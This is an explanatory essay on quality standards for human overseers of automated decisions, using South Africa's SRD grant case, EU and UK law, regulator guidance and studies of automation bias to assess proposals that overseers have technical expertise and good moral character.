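# Quality standards for human overseers of automated decisions: technical expertise and moral character

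## What overseers do and why standards for them have been proposed

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person, or to produce an output that largely settles it. Public agencies use such systems to grant or refuse benefits, banks to score borrowers, and employers to sort job applicants. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act both provide for a human who can check what a system decides. That human is the overseer, a person whose task is to check a system's outputs or operation, with the power to change, reject or stop them. The two laws contain far less about what sort of person the overseer should be. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the technology lawyer Anna Levitina (2024) proposed standards of both technical expertise and moral character to fill this gap.

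### A refused grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how it works in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the social security agency verified their income through automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. Under the regulations, the system's decision was final in many cases. One check treated any bank deposit as income, so a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf could count. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, which Gaffley attributes to the new process.

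The Department of Social Development defended the bank check as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for establishing an applicant's means, in a statement quoted by Daily Maverick (2026). Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court was not persuaded, and declared the check and several other parts of the scheme unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*.

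Suppose the agency now puts a caseworker between the bank check and the refusal. A woman with no income applies after her sister has lent her R1,000 for a funeral. The system registers the deposit and recommends refusal. The caseworker is the overseer, and the agency is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system and appoints the overseer. If the caseworker learns of the loan and approves the grant despite the recommendation, that is an override, a decision to reject or change the system's output.

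Adding the caseworker does not by itself make the decision a human one. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case about the credit-scoring firm SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if another organisation relies on the score decisively. If the caseworker confirmed every refusal, the bank check would still determine the outcome.

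People in the caseworker's position tend to confirm the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits in the United States, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) caution that this bias can persist even when other sources give warning signals. Expertise offers limited protection against it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

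Overseers do not always defer, though. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When their own decision differed from the score, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's heavy reliance on historical data and particular risk factors. A risk score leaves more room for interpretation than "income found", so the benefits caseworker may be more likely to defer than the child welfare workers.

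### When the overseer comes in

In the example, the caseworker reviews the refusal before it takes effect. According to the EDPS, oversight can matter most at this point because the overseer can still prevent the harm. Such review is also expensive, since somebody has to look at every file.

A cheaper arrangement is review on request, in which a caseworker looks at a refusal only if the applicant objects. Much then depends on whether applicants know how to object and what the reviewer is allowed to consider. The High Court found that South Africa's appeals process, which was also online only, repeated the same problem, as allAfrica (2026) reports. A reviewer who sees only the same bank record cannot learn that the R1,000 was a loan. The court therefore required that refused applicants be able to present new evidence on appeal, according to the law firm Fasken's summary, *Breaking barriers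 high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025).

Other overseers monitor the running system instead of individual files. They sample its logs, follow its error rates and can halt it. They might notice that refusals cluster among applicants with a single irregular deposit, a pattern that a caseworker looking at one file would not see. But as the EDPS observes, sampling usually comes too late for the people already refused, and errors outside the sample may stay hidden. A monitor needs some statistics and the standing to stop a large programme, while a caseworker needs to know the benefit rules and how to question an applicant. A single standard for overseers would have to allow for that difference.

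### Levitina's proposal

Levitina argues that putting a human into the process does not guarantee that anyone looks after the applicant's interests, because the human may know too little, trust the system too much or too little, or have biases of their own. EU law makes deployers responsible for providing human intervention, and the AI Act also requires overseers to be competent and trained. But Levitina finds no explicit duty on deployers to include overseers in their accountability arrangements and so ensure that they are competent. The requirements may therefore exist "only on paper". Applicants cannot make up for this, because they have to accept whichever reviewer the agency provides.

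The proposed remedy is to examine both the system and the human, as two parts of one decision process. On this view, an agency that documents how well its bank check works should also document the qualifications and performance of the caseworker who can reverse its result. Levitina suggests doing so through internal policies, detailed job descriptions, periodic assessments of overseers, and records of why they intervened. Much of this could go into the impact assessments (documented reviews of a system's risks and safeguards) that the GDPR and the AI Act already require. The criteria for overseers should cover "competence, knowledge, and moral character".

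Overseers are commonly expected to have competence and knowledge. Levitina builds on the guidance of the AEPD, which advises organisations to examine whether a reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, suitable training, independence and diligence, and the necessary means and time. Nearly all of these are features of the job or of the reviewer's preparation for it; only diligence comes close to a personal quality. Levitina goes further by making moral character a criterion that deployers would apply to their own overseers. *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi, had already drawn on classical philosophy for a framework centred on the people who take part in a decision.

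Levitina states the criterion in a single sentence: overseers should recognise and reduce their own biases and "operate with integrity, prudence, impartiality, sound moral judgement, and benevolence". The paper does not define these five attributes or explain how a deployer could test for them. It proposes regular assessments, but these would cover the accuracy and fairness of decisions, risk management and adherence to ethical standards. A caseworker could score well on all of these without revealing much about their character.

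An agency that wanted to follow the proposal would therefore have to settle several questions. Prudence might be a reason to override a decision or to leave it alone. Benevolence towards the woman with the loan might conflict with impartiality towards applicants whose files nobody reopened. The agency would also need some reason to think that people with these qualities catch more wrongful refusals than others do, a way of telling who has them, and a legal basis for rejecting candidates who lack them. Levitina concedes that money and staff may be short, and that deployers may do only the minimum unless the law requires more.

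### Four conditions of effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by a team from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, gives the most developed account of why an overseer's state of mind matters even when the law provides the overseer with information and an override button. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions from what a person needs to reliably avert a risk. An overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know of that action), self-control (they are able to carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out).

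Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker who has phoned the applicant, knows about the loan and wants to approve the grant lacks this power if the override button only attaches a comment to the file and the refusal still goes out. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. Managers can have a similar effect without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

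Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. In the grant case, this condition fails if the screen shows "income found" but not where the money came from. Even with a working button, an alert and well-disposed caseworker then has no reason to press it. A shortage of time has a similar effect. The AEPD calculates that a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

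Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer has self-control if they can decide on any of the courses of action open to them and then follow it through. They do not mean temperance or strength of will in the everyday moral sense. The caseworker may have the loan agreement on the screen, a working button and the wish to help, but lack self-control because this is the last file of a double shift and they can no longer concentrate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be too dull for a normal person to keep their mind on, in which case the fault lies more with the design of the job than with the person doing it.

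The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer must intend to reduce the risks the role exists to reduce, with due regard to everyone affected. A caseworker can see the loan, have full power to approve the grant, be wide awake, and still confirm the refusal because the office rewards staff for closing files, or because they believe that people who claim grants are cheats. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides the outputs that rank people of colour highly. Meeting the other three conditions makes matters worse in such cases, because an overseer with bad aims can do more damage when well informed and powerful than when ignorant.

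On this account, effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power over it, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker who meets all three conditions and confirms the refusal out of spite is to blame for it. If the caseworker's button does nothing, they are not to blame, even if the agency later names them as the person who signed.

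Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such restrictions affect the overseer's own sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, of which a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one selectable. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six options. Those with one option could still reject it, but doing so would not have saved the drone. The experiment measured how responsible laypeople felt in a simulation, not how caseworkers behave. Still, it suggests that an agency should not expect caseworkers to feel responsible for a refusal they could only confirm.

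### Where competence and character fit

Unlike Levitina's list, the four conditions deliberately leave out competence. Being competent at a task roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, and the conditions already cover both. Sterz and colleagues therefore treat competence as making the conditions more likely to hold. A competent caseworker is more likely to notice that a deposit looks like a loan, to stay attentive and to use the override well, while an incompetent one is unlikely to be effective. Competence does not guarantee effectiveness, however, because even a competent caseworker is ineffective if the override button does not work.

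The four conditions describe a person in a particular situation, so the same person may meet them one day and not another. When deployers set a standard for appointing overseers, they can therefore select only for more lasting factors that make the conditions more likely to be met. Sterz and colleagues list several, such as training, which could help with every condition; expertise in the field, which mainly improves epistemic access; and conscientiousness, a personality trait marked by self-discipline and orderliness, which should support epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They add that working out which factor helps which condition will, in some cases, take considerable empirical research.

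Moral character, meaning a person's relatively lasting dispositions to notice, care about and act on moral reasons, would presumably have a place in the scheme in the same way. But a person can have fitting intentions without good character. A caseworker who checks every refusal carefully for fear of auditors intends to prevent wrongful refusals, and that may be enough while the audits continue. The argument for character must be that good dispositions keep intentions fitting when such pressures are absent or push the other way. Sterz and colleagues do not make that argument, and their scheme supports Levitina's proposal only if the argument is sound.

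The EDPS adopted a modified version of the four conditions in September 2025. Causal power became a demand that the system provide the means to intervene, and epistemic access became access to the relevant information. The EDPS replaced self-control with "agency", the ability to override a decision when appropriate, which it links to authority and to freedom from fear of reprisals. Agency in this sense is close to causal power, so the list no longer covers the exhausted caseworker, although the EDPS deals with attention and overload elsewhere in the same document. It kept fitting intentions and the separate demand for expertise in the relevant field.

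The EDPS also moved much of the burden from the overseer to the organisation. It illustrates unfitting intentions with Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices where the two differed. Many employees passed the notices on without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. This failure of oversight is hard to attribute to poor character, because the EDPS describes staff working to the targets management had set.

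In May 2026, the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess their own arrangements. Its items cover workload limits, authority to halt a system without reprisal, an up-to-date competency matrix for staff who work with critical systems, and training in ethical decision-making. None concerns an operator's intentions or character.

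## What existing law requires of an overseer

The EDPS offers its checklist as an aid to reflection, not a test of legal compliance. The rules that bind deployers are much shorter. In the EU, they consist mainly of one article of the GDPR, a few articles of the AI Act and a directive on platform work. Regulators have added detail in guidance that courts do not have to follow.

### Authority and competence under the GDPR

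Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. In those courts the human was a judge, and other rules already governed who could become one. Article 22 also covers banks, employers and benefits offices, but it contains no description of the human involved.

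That description comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. According to the main passage, which the AEPD quotes, human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's results without influencing them does not meet this standard.

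These words are used to determine whether a decision is automated, not to set qualifications for overseers. Suppose a benefits agency in Europe has an untrained caseworker oversee an automated bank check. Article 22 has no rule on caseworkers' training, so the lack of training doesn't itself breach it. But the agency's refusals remain solely automated decisions, and the agency must justify them by a contract, a law or consent. If the caseworker passes the test, Article 22 doesn't apply to the refusals.

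In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The CNIL had received the original complaint in 2020 from a human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber had used automated systems to deactivate accounts without adequately informing the drivers, and that it planned to appeal. Fines of this size give companies a strong reason to show that a qualified human made the decision.

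The GDPR also provides for human review after the decision. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under the guidelines, this reviewer should have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should look at any further information the person supplies. For the woman whose sister lent her money, that would include the loan agreement.

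In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are lawful. Rijo says the Commission was trying to change the reading in the 2018 guidelines, which treated the article as a general prohibition with exceptions. In October 2026 Rijo still gave the original wording as the law. The proposal covered when an organisation may automate a decision and did not set standards for a reviewer's knowledge or character.

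### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies to fewer systems than the GDPR but regulates overseers in more detail. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act covers only AI, and its recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) exclude software that only executes rules written by people. It would therefore cover a model that learns from past cases to predict undeclared income, but could exclude an automated check that refuses everyone with a bank deposit above a fixed sum. That check could still be subject to the GDPR.

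Article 14 governs how providers, the companies that supply such systems, must design them for oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 4, the provider must deliver the system in a way that enables the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
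- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

For the caseworker, this might mean a manual stating that the model performs badly for people paid in cash, a screen that shows which deposit triggered the alert, and an override that stops the refusal. The list creates duties about the product, although it reads like a description of a good overseer. The provider has to make it possible for the caseworker to understand the system, but whether the caseworker does understand it is a matter for the agency.

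The Commission's draft Act set a higher bar. It required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, according to *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations. That seems more realistic for complex models, which even their developers understand only in part.

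DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises Article 26(2) as requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The word "necessary" ties the standard to the task, so it can cover both the person who monitors a whole benefits programme and the caseworker who reviews single files.

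Article 26(2) still leaves a lot to the deployer, because it sets no syllabus, number of hours or examination. Pinsent Masons reports that during the drafting, members of the European Parliament suggested that overseers be "competent, properly qualified and trained". "Properly qualified" might have meant requiring diplomas or licences. The final version adds a requirement that overseers have authority but drops "properly qualified", so an agency can decide what evidence of competence it accepts. It also does not require the agency to check that competent people review well, which is the continuous assessment that Levitina calls for.

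Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. If such a system matches a face in a crowd to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check for some of the people whom an error would harm most.

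The value of a second verifier depends on whether they see the first one's decision. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel checks reduce the influence of the first judgement on the second. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests parallel checks, though the paragraph does not expressly forbid the second verifier from seeing the first one's decision.

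### The meaning of "competence"

Both the GDPR guidelines and the AI Act depend on the word "competence", which has two meanings in this field. An official is competent in the legal sense if the rules give them the power to decide. In ordinary English, a competent person can do the task well. The AEPD uses the legal sense. In its example, a prisoner applies for parole, and the file includes a computed risk of reoffending. A prison officer lacks competence, however well they understand the case, because they cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision. The agency puts the ability to evaluate a decision under "preparation and training".

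Article 26(2) lists competence and authority separately, so competence there must mean ability; otherwise one of the two words would be redundant. Recital 91 of the AI Act supports this reading by singling out an adequate level of AI literacy as part of the competence that overseers need. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This does not fully define competence, because literacy is only one part of it, but it emphasizes what a person knows and can do. Competence might also include character, but that is a separate question of interpretation.

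Technical standards may be of limited help to deployers. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements in the section containing Article 14. The presumption does not extend to Article 26, which is in a separate section on the obligations of providers and deployers. A standard on human oversight could therefore specify how a provider should design the override without settling who is fit to use it. Similarly, the Act as adopted in 2024 required the Commission to write guidelines on Article 14 but not on Article 26.

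The general duty on AI literacy has become weaker. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, to ensure as far as they could that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to a duty to take measures to support the development of that literacy. According to its recitals, a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. An agency that offers its caseworkers a sensible course would probably comply even if one of them learned little from it.

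The amended Article 4 does not change the requirement in Article 26(2) that the individual overseer have the necessary competence. But the regulation that amended Article 4 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties, including those for systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that EU safety legislation already regulates, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for easing the burden. Until December 2027, the AI Act requires the benefits agency to support its caseworkers' AI literacy but not to appoint a competent overseer. The GDPR's test of authority and competence applies throughout this period.

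### How regulators judge a reviewer

Data protection regulators in Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agree that, for a reviewer's involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding to know when to do so, and access to the relevant facts. They differ in how much they say about the reviewer's conduct and about the pressure an employer can exert.

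The AEPD expects reviewers to know the field in which the decision is made. To dispute an automated diagnosis, a reviewer must be a health professional in the relevant specialty, so a general AI course would not be enough. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) puts more weight on knowledge of the system. Its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that the reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A caseworker who met only the ICO's criterion might understand the income model well and still not know how the benefit rules treat a loan.

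The Dutch Data Protection Authority is more concerned with information the system never had. Its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer who sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another example, a misplaced comma produces an amount so high that the algorithm treats it as a sign of fraud, while a person would recognise a typing error. The authority warns that if reviewers have no room to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. On that view, the caseworker must be able to ask where the R1,000 came from.

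The Dutch Data Protection Authority wants limits on the information reviewers collect, because data protection law restricts how much personal information an organisation may gather and the person concerned may find further questions intrusive. The authority suggests that training should cover when an inquiry is useful and what alternatives exist. The final guidance followed on 23 July 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, retains the requirement to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

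British law has moved furthest from the original GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations may automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The statute now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a phrase that previously came from guidance.

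Under the ICO's draft, a reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the result, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have the training already described, and take account of the relevant data. The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because anyone whose file was not opened has received a solely automated decision. Sampling a benefits system's logs may be valuable, but under this test it does not turn thousands of refusals into human decisions. Designing the system does not count as review either, because it happens long before anyone applies.

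The ICO's work on recruitment shows that a reviewer can be properly prepared and still not be meaningfully involved in a decision. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence pointed to decisions without meaningful involvement.

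The manager in this example had knowledge and authority but lacked something else, perhaps diligence or perhaps just time, since the ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying on scores when applications came in large numbers. The legal test concerns what the reviewer did with each file, so neither a certificate of competence nor, presumably, a good character reference can satisfy it.

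The draft may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that it plans to use the resulting guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Independence and human judgement

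Of the three regulators, the AEPD discusses independence in the most detail. It warns that an organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, cap the number of outputs they can dispute, or put staff who raise disputes at a disadvantage. Reviewers or their superiors may also treat the system as an authority and hardly ever challenge it. The agency recommends continuous review of the decision process, sometimes by more than one person, with assurances that reviewers carry out their duties diligently.

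The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives an example of pressure from an employer, in which an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors may be experts with full power to decide each claim, but their instructions prevent them from giving the policyholder's interests proper weight. The regulator says assessors should take those interests into account.

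It also asks what a human contributes that an algorithm lacks. Its answers, drawn from the literature, include ethics, empathy, conscience, moral ability, experience and creativity, which it groups under the heading of human discretion. In one example, an interviewer doubts that a candidate can lead, but an algorithm has given the candidate 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer may give way because a number is easier to defend than an impression. The authority concedes that the interviewer's impression, rather than the score, could be biased.

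Conscience and moral ability are terms for character, but this passage uses them to describe what people in general can add to a decision made with software. A deployer could accept all of it without preferring a conscientious applicant for the overseer's job to a careless one, a preference that Levitina's proposal would introduce.

### Platform work and California

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects overseers more than the AI Act does. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. These companies must have enough staff to oversee and evaluate the effects of individual decisions that automated systems make or support. The staff must have the competence, training and authority for the task, including the power to override a decision. The directive protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment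 for doing this work.

If a delivery company dismisses an overseer for reinstating 40 couriers in a week after the fraud software misread their location data, the overseer has a legal claim. A caseworker dismissed for correcting similar errors in benefit applicants' cases would have to rely on general employment law or whistleblower rules, because Article 26(2) of the AI Act mentions authority and support but not protection from reprisals.

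The directive also requires platforms to have a person make some decisions, including any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, the kind at issue in the Uber case. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

California takes a narrower approach. Rijo reports that its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisionmaking technology in July 2025 and that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A reviewer can keep a business outside them only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. This resembles the GDPR test, except that California spells out the required knowledge in the rules themselves. That knowledge is modest, since a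 reviewer has to know how to use the output but not how the system produces it or when it tends to fail. The rules also apply to businesses and not to public agencies, so they would not help someone refused by a Californian benefits office.

### Qualities named in the texts

The table covers explicit criteria for the person doing the review. Several of the texts also require the reviewer to consider the relevant data, which in practice takes some diligence even where the text does not use that word.

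| Text | Knowledge or competence | Training | Authority | Independence or diligence | Moral quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines (2018) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 26(2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protection from reprisals | No |
| California's test of human involvement | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AEPD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | No, unless diligence counts |
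| Dutch Data Protection Authority, draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warns of pressure from the employer's interests | Conscience and empathy, as things humans can contribute |
| ICO, draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EDPS, 2025 paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Freedom from fear of consequences | Fitting intentions |

The binding texts name no moral quality that an overseer must have. The closest thing is the EDPS's demand for fitting intentions, but the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so a deployer would not break the law merely by ignoring that demand. The paper recommends clear roles, ethical training and a workplace culture of responsibility. It does not propose screening recruits for their intentions.

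## Technical expertise: knowing the system, the field and one's own limits

All the texts in the table ask for knowledge or competence, but they differ on whether an overseer should know the field, the system or only how to use the output. A fuller standard would require technical expertise, meaning knowledge of the system, knowledge of the field it is used in, and the skill to apply both in a review. That skill depends on overseers knowing how their own judgement goes wrong when they work with a machine.

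### Three kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of the system covers its purpose, the data it uses and the cases in which it tends to fail. For example, an engineer who maintains a tool for detecting bleeding in head scans may know that it often misses small bleeds in images from an older scanner. The engineer then knows which results to distrust, but cannot tell from one of those images whether the patient is bleeding.

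Knowing the field lets an overseer judge an output on its merits, but not identify where the system is weak. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in several cases. The errors were especially worrying for rare cancers and unusual patients, which its training had not covered well. IBM relied on oncologists to catch such mistakes, but many lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

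Overseers who know their own limits expect the system's output to sway their judgement, and their attention to fade when errors are rare. They may therefore form their own view of a case before looking at the output. A psychologist who studies automation bias would know to do this, but would lack the knowledge of the field needed to read a medical scan and the knowledge of the system needed to say which scanner causes problems.

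One overseer need not know the system, the field and their own limits equally well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for a gradual decline in the model's performance, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand retraining. The radiologist still has to know enough about the system to recognise problems to report to the developer. Dividing the work also risks making responsibility diffuse, as the team found when it applied its framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

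### Errors after review

An expert overseer should leave fewer errors than the system would make alone. Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and an overseer reviews them all. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of the wrong outputs that the overseer overrides. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the correct outputs that they override. If each decision is simply to grant or refuse, overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a correct output creates an error. The number of errors after review is then

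500(1 − *h*) + 9,500*f*

where 500(1 − *h*) counts the errors the overseer misses and 9,500*f* counts those they introduce.

| Overseer | *h* | *f* | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.01 | 350 | 95 | 445 |

A and B catch the same 300 errors, but B leaves the agency with more errors than it had without an overseer. C catches half as many and still improves the outcome. An agency that counted only the errors its overseers caught would rate A and B equally and C last. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore requires a test to measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

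The overseer breaks even when the total equals the original 500:

500(1 − *h*) + 9,500*f* = 500
9,500*f* = 500*h*
*f* = *h*/19

There are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so an overseer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. With a hit rate of 0.6, the false override rate must therefore stay below about 3.2%. Even an overseer who catches every error does harm if they override more than about 5.3% of the correct outputs.

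This requirement gets harder to meet as the system improves. If it made only 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, the condition would be *f* = *h*/99, which at a hit rate of 0.6 allows a false override rate of about 0.6%. The hit rate might also fall. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational for people to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may fall into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

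The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a benefits agency might not. Refusing a grant to someone with no income may do far more harm than paying R370 to someone who does not qualify. If correcting one of the system's errors were worth five times as much as avoiding an error by the overseer, the condition would be *f* = 5*h*/19, or about 16% at a hit rate of 0.6. The agency would have to justify that weight and tell its overseers about it. The EDPS suggests instructing operators to watch for false positives or false negatives, depending on how each affects people.

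An overseer can catch more wrong outputs by becoming more suspicious, but they will then also override more correct ones. Expertise should instead make them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Many experiments on automation bias do not separate these two effects, because they measure only how often people follow a system's advice.

### Experience in the field

The mammography study that the EDPS cites (Dratsch et al., 2023) does allow some separation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the details. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

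| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion correct | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The groups performed almost identically when the suggestion was correct, so the very experienced radiologists seem to have been better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. A hospital that looked only at routine cases would therefore hardly notice the value of experience. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI product.

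Most later experiments also found that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a strong protective effect of more advanced training in breast imaging, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The 20 residents in that experiment read written case descriptions instead of images.

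Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone deferred to a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

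More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had felt confident when working alone. Those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. An overseer's confidence in a decision is therefore not proof that they reached it independently. Relying less on the AI is not always better, since it can also mean rejecting good advice.

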